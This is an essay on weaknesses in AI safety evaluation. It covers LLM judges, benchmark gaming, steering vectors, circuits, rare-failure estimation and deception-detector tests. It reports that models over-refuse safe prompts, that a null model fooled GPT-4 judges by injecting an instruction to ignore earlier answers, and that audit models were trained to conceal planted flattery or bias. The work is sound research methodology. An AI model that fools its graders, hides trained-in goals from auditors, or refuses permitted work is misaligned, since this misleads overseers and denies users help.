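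Verdicts also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy, then reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt runs twice. With a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording the policy changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt.

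In Weng and colleagues' headline figures, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of judges' verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The smaller effect of meaningless changes can still matter if a team tries several wordings of its judge's prompt and chooses one based on how it scores the team's method.

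In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on larger changes to the definition of safety. Some of the test policies reversed a whole category, for example by classifying sexual content as safe. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training, regardless of their instructions. The results are compatible if judges can follow a stricter or looser version of a familiar policy but not an unfamiliar one. If a team builds a model for crime reporters and its policy allows descriptions of violence, the judge's scores might therefore measure how well the model follows the judge's policy instead of the team's.

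### What 80% agreement with people shows

Researchers often defend a judge by saying that it agrees with people about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues make this argument for GPT-4o, citing an earlier benchmark study. The figure is an average over the responses in that study, and a trained model's responses can be very different from those, especially if the judge helped train it.

The figure also fits poorly with a very low attack success rate. Suppose GPT-4o disagreed with people on 20% of the final model's responses but flagged only 0.81% of them as harmful. False alarms could account for at most 0.81 percentage points of the disagreement. The other 19 or so points would have to be harmful responses that GPT-4o judged safe, so the true attack success rate would be about 20%.

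The true rate is probably much lower, because most of the responses are presumably refusals, which are easy to judge. In that case agreement on these responses is well above 80%, and the published figure is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy here. The team needs to know how many of the responses the judge passed were harmful.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's consistency by rewording its instructions. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.91 for final answers alone but 0.67 for complete outputs, including the reasoning. They used the complete-output scores to choose the training pairs. At that correlation, one set of scores accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the other. Hu and colleagues describe this as consistent behaviour, but it leaves a lot of room for training to favour responses that merely suit one wording of the prompt.

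### When a second judge helps

The simplest remedy is to use a different judge for the final score. In the worked example, let s be the share of the first judge's missed responses that the second judge also misses. The second judge will measure B's harm rate as

40% × (1 − s)

If the second judge misses a tenth of harmful responses regardless of style, s is 0.1, and the judge gives B a rate of 36% and A a rate of 18%. It still ranks A first as long as s is below 0.55. If s is 1, it gives B a rate of 0%, as the first judge did. The second judge therefore has to make different mistakes from the first, but it doesn't have to be more accurate.

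Two judges are likely to share errors in several situations:

- They are the same model with different instructions. In the study by Weng and colleagues, equivalent wordings changed fewer than a tenth of verdicts beyond normal variation, so a reworded judge is still largely the same judge.
- They learned from the same data, or one learned from the other's labels.
- They lack the same knowledge. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average.

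Choosing a judge from another developer avoids only some of these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. A rule-based judge and one built on GPT-4 both often marked these safe responses as harmful, although the two judges had almost nothing in common.

A committee of judges also helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful responses independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%, but the vote still misses 10% if they all miss the same responses.

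Han and Takahashi's committee of judges consisted of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. All three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 responses, less than the 25% expected if each had guessed at random between the two possible labels. The committee's scores gave a safety gain of 8.5 points on the Llama models, but the judges' individual scores for the same responses gave gains of 12.1, −0.1 and −0.1. On the Qwen models the committee's gain was 3.5 points, higher than any single judge's, which ranged from −22.0 to 2.0. (The individual figures leave out two of the eight Llama models and one of the four Qwen models.) Han and Takahashi treat the disagreement as a reason to rely on the majority, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the gain is real.

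Unanimous verdicts aren't necessarily right either. When the researchers brought in a fourth judge, it agreed with 90.5% of the committee's unanimous verdicts on a general safety benchmark but with only 39.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark. The second figure covers just 28 responses, and the fourth judge may have been wrong. Settling this would require human labels, which the study doesn't have.

Human labels are the best remedy if people label a random sample of the finished method's responses, including those that the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that a judge had flagged, which reveals false alarms but not misses. In a random sample of 100 responses from method B, people would find about 40 harmful ones, which would make the failure obvious.

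Labels from before the optimisation are much less useful. On the original model, the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, so a team could try to correct a measured rate by dividing it by 0.9. This gives the right answer for method A (18% / 0.9 = 20%), but it gives 0% for method B.

The number of labels needed depends on the claim. To claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%, people would have to read about 300 randomly chosen responses and find none harmful.

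## Trivial methods that score well

An easy way to test a metric is to score a method that cannot work. If a chatbot that gives every user the same reply scores highly, the metric is broken. Such a chatbot is a degenerate solution, meaning a method that scores well in a way that obviously defeats the metric's purpose.

Researchers often confuse degenerate solutions, which score well without doing the task, with simple methods that score well because they do it. Suppose deleting a few words from the training data removes a classifier's bias as well as a complicated new technique does. The metric may be sound, but the task did not need the new technique. The researchers then need a harder task or a more modest claim, rather than the better metric that a degenerate solution would require.

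### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, the best possible result for a defence. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) calls such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". To detect this kind of failure, it uses 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. A model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on these, so the test also has 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

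Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. Judged by attack success rate alone, Llama 2 would have looked much better than Mistral, and its frequent refusals of safe prompts would not have shown up. After this and other criticism, Meta removed Llama 2's default system prompt, which lowered full refusals to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%.

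Researchers can compare a defence with random refusal if they measure both the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of safe prompts that get an answer. Refusing a random share q of all requests multiplies both numbers by 1 − q. A useful defence should lower the ASR more than random refusal does while answering the same share of safe prompts.

*TRACE* (2026), which trains models to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation, gives enough data for the comparison. These are its results for Llama 3.1 8B:

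| Model | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Average ASR of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5% | 56.4% |
| Weakest setting of the defence | 12.2% | 31.3% |
| Strongest setting | 47.5% | 23.6% |

The weakest setting does far better than random refusals, which would have lowered the ASR only to about 52% if they had rejected the same share of safe prompts. But adding random refusals to the weakest setting until the model refused 47.5% of the safe prompts would have lowered the ASR to about 19%. By this measure, the strongest setting is worse than that combination.

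The comparison is somewhat harsh on real defences, because XSTest's prompts are meant to look dangerous and a random defence would refuse ordinary requests as often as it refused these. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences consistently caused more needless refusals on XSTest than on 1,000 ordinary user queries. An attacker could also retry after a random refusal.

A defence that acts only when a detector recognises an attack may avoid increasing refusals of harmless prompts. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector fired on all the jailbroken harmful prompts and on none of 100 harmless ones, so the refusal rate on the harmless prompts did not change. With only 100 harmless prompts, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

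Over-refusal tests matter more as models approach the maximum scores on safety tests. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) notes that average accuracy on widely used safety tests is at least 99% in one evaluation framework and 97.5% in another. It also found that safety and over-refusal were strongly linked across 24 models, so ranking models by safety score partly ranks them by general caution.

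For AI agents, researchers can measure whether the agent finishes its task. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) gives no credit for task success to an agent that detects an attack and stops. Agents that completed more tasks under attack tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57), which the paper presents as a fundamental trade-off. The evidence for this is thin, because the reported significance level implies a sample of only about 13 models, and in one of the paper's examples Grok-4 detected the attack and still completed the task.

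### A constant answer that won chatbot benchmarks

Finding a degenerate solution can take work. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the user asks. Their best null model scored higher than the best verified chatbot on three popular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified chatbot |
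|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The text exploited the format in which the judge, a version of GPT-4, received the answers. On AlpacaEval, it contained an instruction to ignore the earlier answers, followed by two empty answers to a fake instruction to output nothing. A judge given two identical answers tends to choose the one listed first, and the researchers had labelled the fake answers so that this choice counted as a win. This text alone had a win rate of 76.8%. Adding a nonsense prefix, found by an automated search without access to the benchmark's questions, raised the win rate to 86.5%.

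AlpacaEval introduced a length correction to stop chatbots from winning with long answers. The correction favoured the null model's short answer and raised its win rate above the uncorrected 76.9%.

Simpler constant responses, such as "Pick me!", won less than 1% of the time. A team that tried only these would have wrongly concluded that the benchmark was safe. However, Zheng and colleagues attacked the judge deliberately, and they note that the benchmarks' ordinary rankings correlate highly with human votes. The result is therefore weak evidence against scores from teams that don't attack the judge, but a much more serious warning for anyone who uses such a judge as a training reward or lets an AI agent search for whatever raises the score.

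### Features from a model that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide another example. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so an SAE cannot find learned concepts in it.

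The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored the interpretability of 100 features from each SAE automatically, by measuring how well a description of each feature predicted its activity. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was clearer for the smallest models and narrowed for larger ones. In a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

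One likely explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If the word "Tuesday" produces similar activations whenever it appears, an SAE can learn a "Tuesday" feature that is easy to describe and predict. The description is correct, so the interpretability score is working as designed, but it doesn't measure whether the feature comes from anything the model learned.

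Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activity across different words did separate trained models from random ones. Entropy is low when a feature responds to only one or a few words. In trained models it rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features, but in random models it stayed low. Entropy would still be a poor target, because the control with random word vectors also had high entropy.

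The study covers only one family of models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend random models as a routine baseline.

### Prompting against SAEs

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and of detecting the concept in text. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model only repeat "Golden Gate Bridge". Such a response might get ratings of 2, 0 and 1, which have an ordinary average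 of 1 but a harmonic mean of 0.

For detection, the researchers reported the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
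| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as the SAE. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a baseline's performance on one task may not predict its performance on another.

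The detection results are less informative about SAEs than they seem. Counting words, without access to the model's activations, came within 0.03 of the best method, probably because a language model had written the test passages in predictable ways. Much of the SAE's deficit also came from how its feature was chosen, since using labelled examples to choose it raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' weakness.

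Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this point in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling SAE features, matching them to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

This is good evidence that *AxBench* underestimated what SAEs can do. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with the old LoRA score and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also did better on these concepts, so the concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result shows that an SAE can steer well towards some concepts, but a user may need a concept for which the SAE has no good feature.

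### Deleting gendered words

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) as a method for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. A person inspects the SAE features that most affect the classifier and switches off those irrelevant to the task. The researchers tried it on a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors in short biographies. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. On test data without this pattern, the classifier was 63% accurate. SHIFT with further fine-tuning raised accuracy to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on unbiased data.

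*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports a much simpler solution. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, then training a new classifier on a different layer from the one in the original experiment, gave 93.7% accuracy. At the original layer, accuracy was 86.5%, so SHIFT still had an advantage there, but someone who only wants an unbiased classifier can use the better layer.

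After word deletion, the classifier really can tell nurses from professors without relying on gender, so its high score is accurate, unlike that of Zheng and colleagues' null model. The problem, according to the post, is that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT or similar methods.

### What a strong baseline implies

In a 2025 online discussion of such results, Sam Marks, first author of the SHIFT paper, drew two lessons. The first was that the task was less impressive than researchers had thought, so the experiment did less to validate the method. The second was that interpretability beats simpler approaches on fewer tasks than they had thought, which makes interpretability as a whole less important. How much each lesson applies depends on the case. When semantic search did well in an auditing game, where researchers look for a model's hidden goal, he drew the second lesson almost entirely.

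In a comment on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Marks distinguishes between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it outperforms the alternatives. SHIFT did work as intended. But Marks notes that it may have succeeded only by doing the equivalent of deleting words, in which case it would also fail on tasks where word deletion is impossible. He therefore finds it shaky to argue that nothing suggests SHIFT would fail on those tasks.

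The post's other experiments partly support his worry. The original researchers had switched off 55 features, 10 of which came from the embedding layer, where the model represents individual words before processing their context. Switching off only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the combination of gender and profession with the worst results. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84.0% and 58.5%, so those features accounted for most of the improvement on average but left accuracy low for one group.

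### A checking procedure

These cases suggest four checks before a team claims that a new method is an improvement:

| What to score | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| A constant output, such as a refusal | The metric is broken, or needs a second metric beside it |
| A random or untrained version of the model or method | The metric does not depend on what the model or method has learned |
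| A plain prompt | The task does not require access to the model's internals |
| A linear probe, or word counts | Labelled examples are enough to solve the task |

The constant response should suit the metric. Refusing every prompt is the natural choice for attack success rate, and complying with every prompt is the natural choice for over-refusal. If anything will be optimised against a judge, the team should also search for a constant response that fools it, because the simple ones Zheng and colleagues tried did not fool theirs. For a sparse autoencoder, a team can randomise the language model, as Heap and colleagues did, or parts of the autoencoder, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

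The prompt and the probe need as much tuning as the new method. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of its own method and one version of a baseline, all equally good. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the team's best version will, on average, score about 5 points higher than the baseline by luck.

These checks make sense at the start of a project. A prompt takes minutes to try, and if it solves the problem, the team can save months of work or look for a harder problem. Another participant in the discussion with Marks recommended always trying strong baselines on a new project, and getting excited about interpretability only where those baselines perform poorly.

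When a baseline ties with the new method, the team should also compare what each one requires. Word deletion works only if somebody already knows that gender is the problem and can list the relevant words, while SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody had noticed. The experiment's accuracy score did not measure this advantage.

### Methods that lose now but may win later

A new method may be worth developing even if it loses to a mature one. For example, about a year after *AxBench*, Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels greatly improved SAE steering. Simple methods may also stop working as models change. For this reason, the participant who recommended strong baselines still considers interpretability worthwhile, even though today people can often explain well enough why a model did something without it.

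Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no dataset isolates the part that matters. For example, one model might tell users what it believes, while another tells them what they already believe. The two give the same answers whenever those beliefs agree, so researchers may struggle to collect examples that train a probe to tell them apart. Another participant doubts that this would be a problem in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating the data as they would into interpretability.

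These arguments justify further research, but not a claim that the method is useful now. Developers could also use them to defend any method indefinitely, unless they name a task on which simple methods fail and then make progress on it. The post on SHIFT suggests one such task, improving a probe that detects deception, and says success there would be conclusive proof that SHIFT is useful. One success would not be conclusive if the team had tried many versions. It would still be much better evidence than the result on nurses and professors, provided word deletion and a well-tuned probe had failed on the same data.

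## Averages that hide unreliable individual cases

A method can beat every simple baseline on average and still make results worse on many inputs. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of refusing each harmful request. Method A raises that probability by 20 points for 70% of the requests and lowers it by 13.3 points for the other 30%, so the average gain is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 13.3 ≈ 10 points. Method B has a smaller average gain, but it raises the probability by 8 points for every request.

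A team that selects by average will keep A. But an attacker who discovers which requests got worse under A can concentrate on those. A single attempt at one of them succeeds 38% of the time under A, compared with 25% with neither A nor B and 17% under B.

If the requests arrive at random and every failure does the same harm, A is the better method, since it lets through 150 harmful requests in 1,000 and B lets through 170. The average is the wrong summary when somebody can choose the inputs or when a single failure is unacceptable, and many safety projects exist for those situations.

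### Steering vectors, input by input

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues ran the first large study of how steering vectors affect individual inputs. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about one trait or behaviour. For each input they measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. If a vector works, increasing its strength should increase this difference.

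For every behaviour, the steering vector had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. For several behaviours, these "anti-steerable" inputs made up almost half of the total. Part of the cause was trivial, in that some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or option A rather than option B, even though the researchers had balanced these in the training data. In some datasets such biases explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

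*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the training prompts on Llama 2 7B, using 36 of these behaviours. All seven had a positive average effect, but the vectors shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of test inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably also shift the model the wrong way on about half the inputs, so a steering vector that does so on 50% doesn't reliably push the model in either direction.

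A lower logit difference does not always change the model's answer, so the share of answers that got worse is probably smaller than a third. Both studies also used only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviours steer reliably. The first is agreement between examples. A steering vector is the average of many differences between pairs of activations, and it works better when most of those differences point roughly the same way. The second is separability, meaning that activations for the two kinds of answer overlap little along the vector. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that both were significantly correlated with the share of anti-steerable inputs, which are inputs where steering shifts the model away from the intended behaviour.

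*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviours between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative activations. This seems to conflict with Braun's result, but separability depends on the gap relative to the spread of the activations, so a large gap helps little if the spread is large too. The study also scored how strongly the model's output expressed a trait, while Braun used logit differences.

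Later work has done more to improve predictions of when steering works than to make steering reliable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between the effect of steering and a measure of how accessible a concept is in the model's activations. That helps a team choose which concepts to steer, but someone who relies on a vector also needs to know which inputs it will fail on. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict whether steering will succeed on a given input from the first steps of the model's response.

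Steering harder doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard steering strengths. (This is a different failure from moving the wrong way, as a third did, so the two figures are not comparable.) At a strength of 8, the vector almost always shifted the logit difference, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic. Tuning the strength until every input "succeeded" would therefore make the model unusable despite its perfect score.

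### Circuits that are faithful on average

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think carries out a particular task. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they ablate the rest of the network by replacing its activations with uninformative ones, then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the most studied circuit in a language model. This GPT-2 circuit completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Ann". Faithfulness here is the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that remains after ablating the rest of the model. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%.

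That figure depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, which looks excellent even though the circuit recovers 50% on one prompt and 250% on the other. Averaging those percentages gives 150%. The discoverers divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead and got a substantially higher score.

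The percentage varied widely between prompts under either method. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from prompts on which the full model hardly preferred either name, which puts the percentage's divisor close to zero. They are weak evidence about the circuit, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss. Someone who adds and removes components until the average is near 100% may end up with a circuit whose overshoots on some prompts cancel its shortfalls on others. Miller and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to report both the average and the worst case.

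Choices about the ablation moved the score too:

- Ablating connections between components, rather than whole components, raised it.
- Filling in activations from another sentence gave lower scores than filling in average activations.
- Ablating at every word position, and not only at the positions outside the circuit, lowered it.

The seven earlier studies the paper reviews all used different combinations of such choices, and often no single combination is the correct one. In a tiny model that researchers built by hand, one connection carried only information about word positions. The connection belongs to the circuit if its activations are replaced with zeros, which destroys this information, but it can be left out if they are replaced with activations from another input, which preserves it. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model because the "true"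 circuit was defined using zeros, while the methods used activations from another input. When the type of replacement matched, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

In the steering and circuit studies, the individual results showed the bad cases that the averages hid, but a rare failure may not appear in the data at all. Even 300 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence, because a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, n tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tests, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million.

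A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, but it will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) contrasts this with a 99.999% reliable system, which would fail about 10 times. Both would usually get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. The study concentrated its tests where failures are likely and found that the failure rates of models with accuracies above 99.9% still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

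### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research had a language model continue short stories and tried to train a classifier that would reject every continuation in which a character was injured. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes how contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, some using a tool that suggested word substitutions. The researchers then retrained the classifier on what the contractors found.

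In a random sample of about 100,000 snippets, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries, or 0.08%. Human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. But the classifier had also missed two before any adversarial training. The low rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a moderate improvement or decline. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

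Adversarial training doubled the time a contractor with the tool needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labels, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The classifier was therefore very reliable on ordinary stories but easy to defeat on purpose.

The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or removed the most blatant failures. After publication, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a clearly injurious example that the final classifier accepted. The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. It did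 not see the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the model was small and the contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases.

This is only partly a case of project-level Goodharting, because the researchers published the attack times next to the miss rate, where readers could see the weakness. Reporting the miss rate alone would have been accurate but much more misleading.

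### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a query that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one. They measure this "elicitation probability" for every query in a small test, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries.

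The method assumes that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold steps bring it to about 1.69, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 2%.

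When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model. Across all their settings for this forecast, the method also underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if an attacker adapts.

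Other methods make failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of the answer counts as only a thousandth of one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) move towards severe behaviour in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of cases, three stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

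OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model on conversations like those it will have after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases. When the change was smaller, it did better in only 3 of 9. Eshra and colleagues point out that this kind of direct measurement becomes less precise as events become rarer.

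Developers also cannot easily collect realistic examples of rare failures to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for generating them and found none that was both efficient and faithful to what the model would produce.

### What to report beside the average

In the example with methods A and B, several other summaries would have revealed the problem.

| Summary | Original model | Method A | Method B |
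|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Share of requests made worse | – | 30% | 0% |
| 10th percentile of refusal rates | 75% | 62% | 83% |
| Attacker's chance of success in three attempts at the weakest request | 58% | 77% | 43% |

The share of inputs made worse is a suitable metric for any method that modifies an existing model, such as a steering vector. If the model's answers vary between runs, the team has to run each input many times. Otherwise, an input the method does not affect will look worse about half the time.

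Low percentiles are useful when every user needs a minimum level of reliability. They require large tests, since the 1st percentile of 500 inputs depends on about five of them. The team should report the chance of at least one failure over the expected number of uses when an attacker can provoke a failure by retrying, or when a single failure would be serious. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

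Results for the worst group, such as one language or one type of request, can show that failures are not spread evenly. But picking the lowest of many scores also favors groups that had bad luck in the test. If 20 groups all have a true success rate of 80% and the team tests each on 50 inputs, the lowest score will average about 69% by chance alone. Testing that group again on new inputs will show whether the weakness is real.

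An average is enough when failures are recoverable and about equally harmful, nobody is searching for inputs that cause them, and the test resembles actual use. For example, an average is enough to measure how often a chatbot needlessly refuses ordinary questions. Averages are also adequate for discarding weak methods early in a project, if those methods are meant to help on most inputs rather than only on a few dangerous ones.

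## Test sets and test models built by a method's own authors

People who develop a method often build its test too, because some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of reasonable size and others are hard to recognise. Strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, may be both. To measure how well a detector catches it, researchers need transcripts that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack such transcripts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adds that when misalignment occurs naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding influences are hard to control.

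### How researchers plant a flaw

Many of these tests use a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 of them to compare auditing tools, which help an investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose a base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.
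2. For each behaviour, they had a language model write training data. One version consisted of 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other consisted of 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of the base model on each version.
4. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions, rewrote them to reveal nothing, and trained the models further. They did this in two ways, the harsher of which also penalised the original confessions.
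5. They checked that each model showed its behaviour more often than the base model did, and that it rarely confessed.

The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two kinds of data and two kinds of training against confession. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted in each model, they can count how often a tool finds it, much as they can with synthetic models whose features are known. They can also repeat the test with a fresh AI investigator, whereas human auditors in a blind auditing game cannot play again once they know the answer.

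### How the test comes to depend on the method

Consider again a lie detector that recognises only written admissions of lying. To test it, a team trains a model organism to lie and collects 1,000 false answers. In 400 of them, the model's written reasoning contains an admission. In the other 600, nobody can tell whether the model lied or made a mistake, so the team drops them as unreliable. The detector catches all the remaining 400 and scores 100%. If the other 600 were lies too, its real detection rate is 40%.

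The detector and the labels rest on the same assumption, that a lie comes with an admission. Smith and colleagues raise this problem about any test that takes its labels from a model's reasoning. The team was not careless and did not tune the detector on the test.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at AISI compared four lie detectors on 13 model organisms they had trained themselves. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5). The three detectors that did not read it had median scores between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues say that filtering the training examples this way explains part of the gap.

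A team can also unintentionally fit a test to its method by repeatedly adjusting the test. When a detector fails on a new organism, the team may reasonably suspect that training did not instil the flaw and train the organism again, but it has no reason to check when the detector succeeds. If a worthless detector has a 20% chance of passing on any one organism, it has a 67% chance of passing on at least one of five. This is the same selection effect as before, except that the team is now choosing between tests.

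### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

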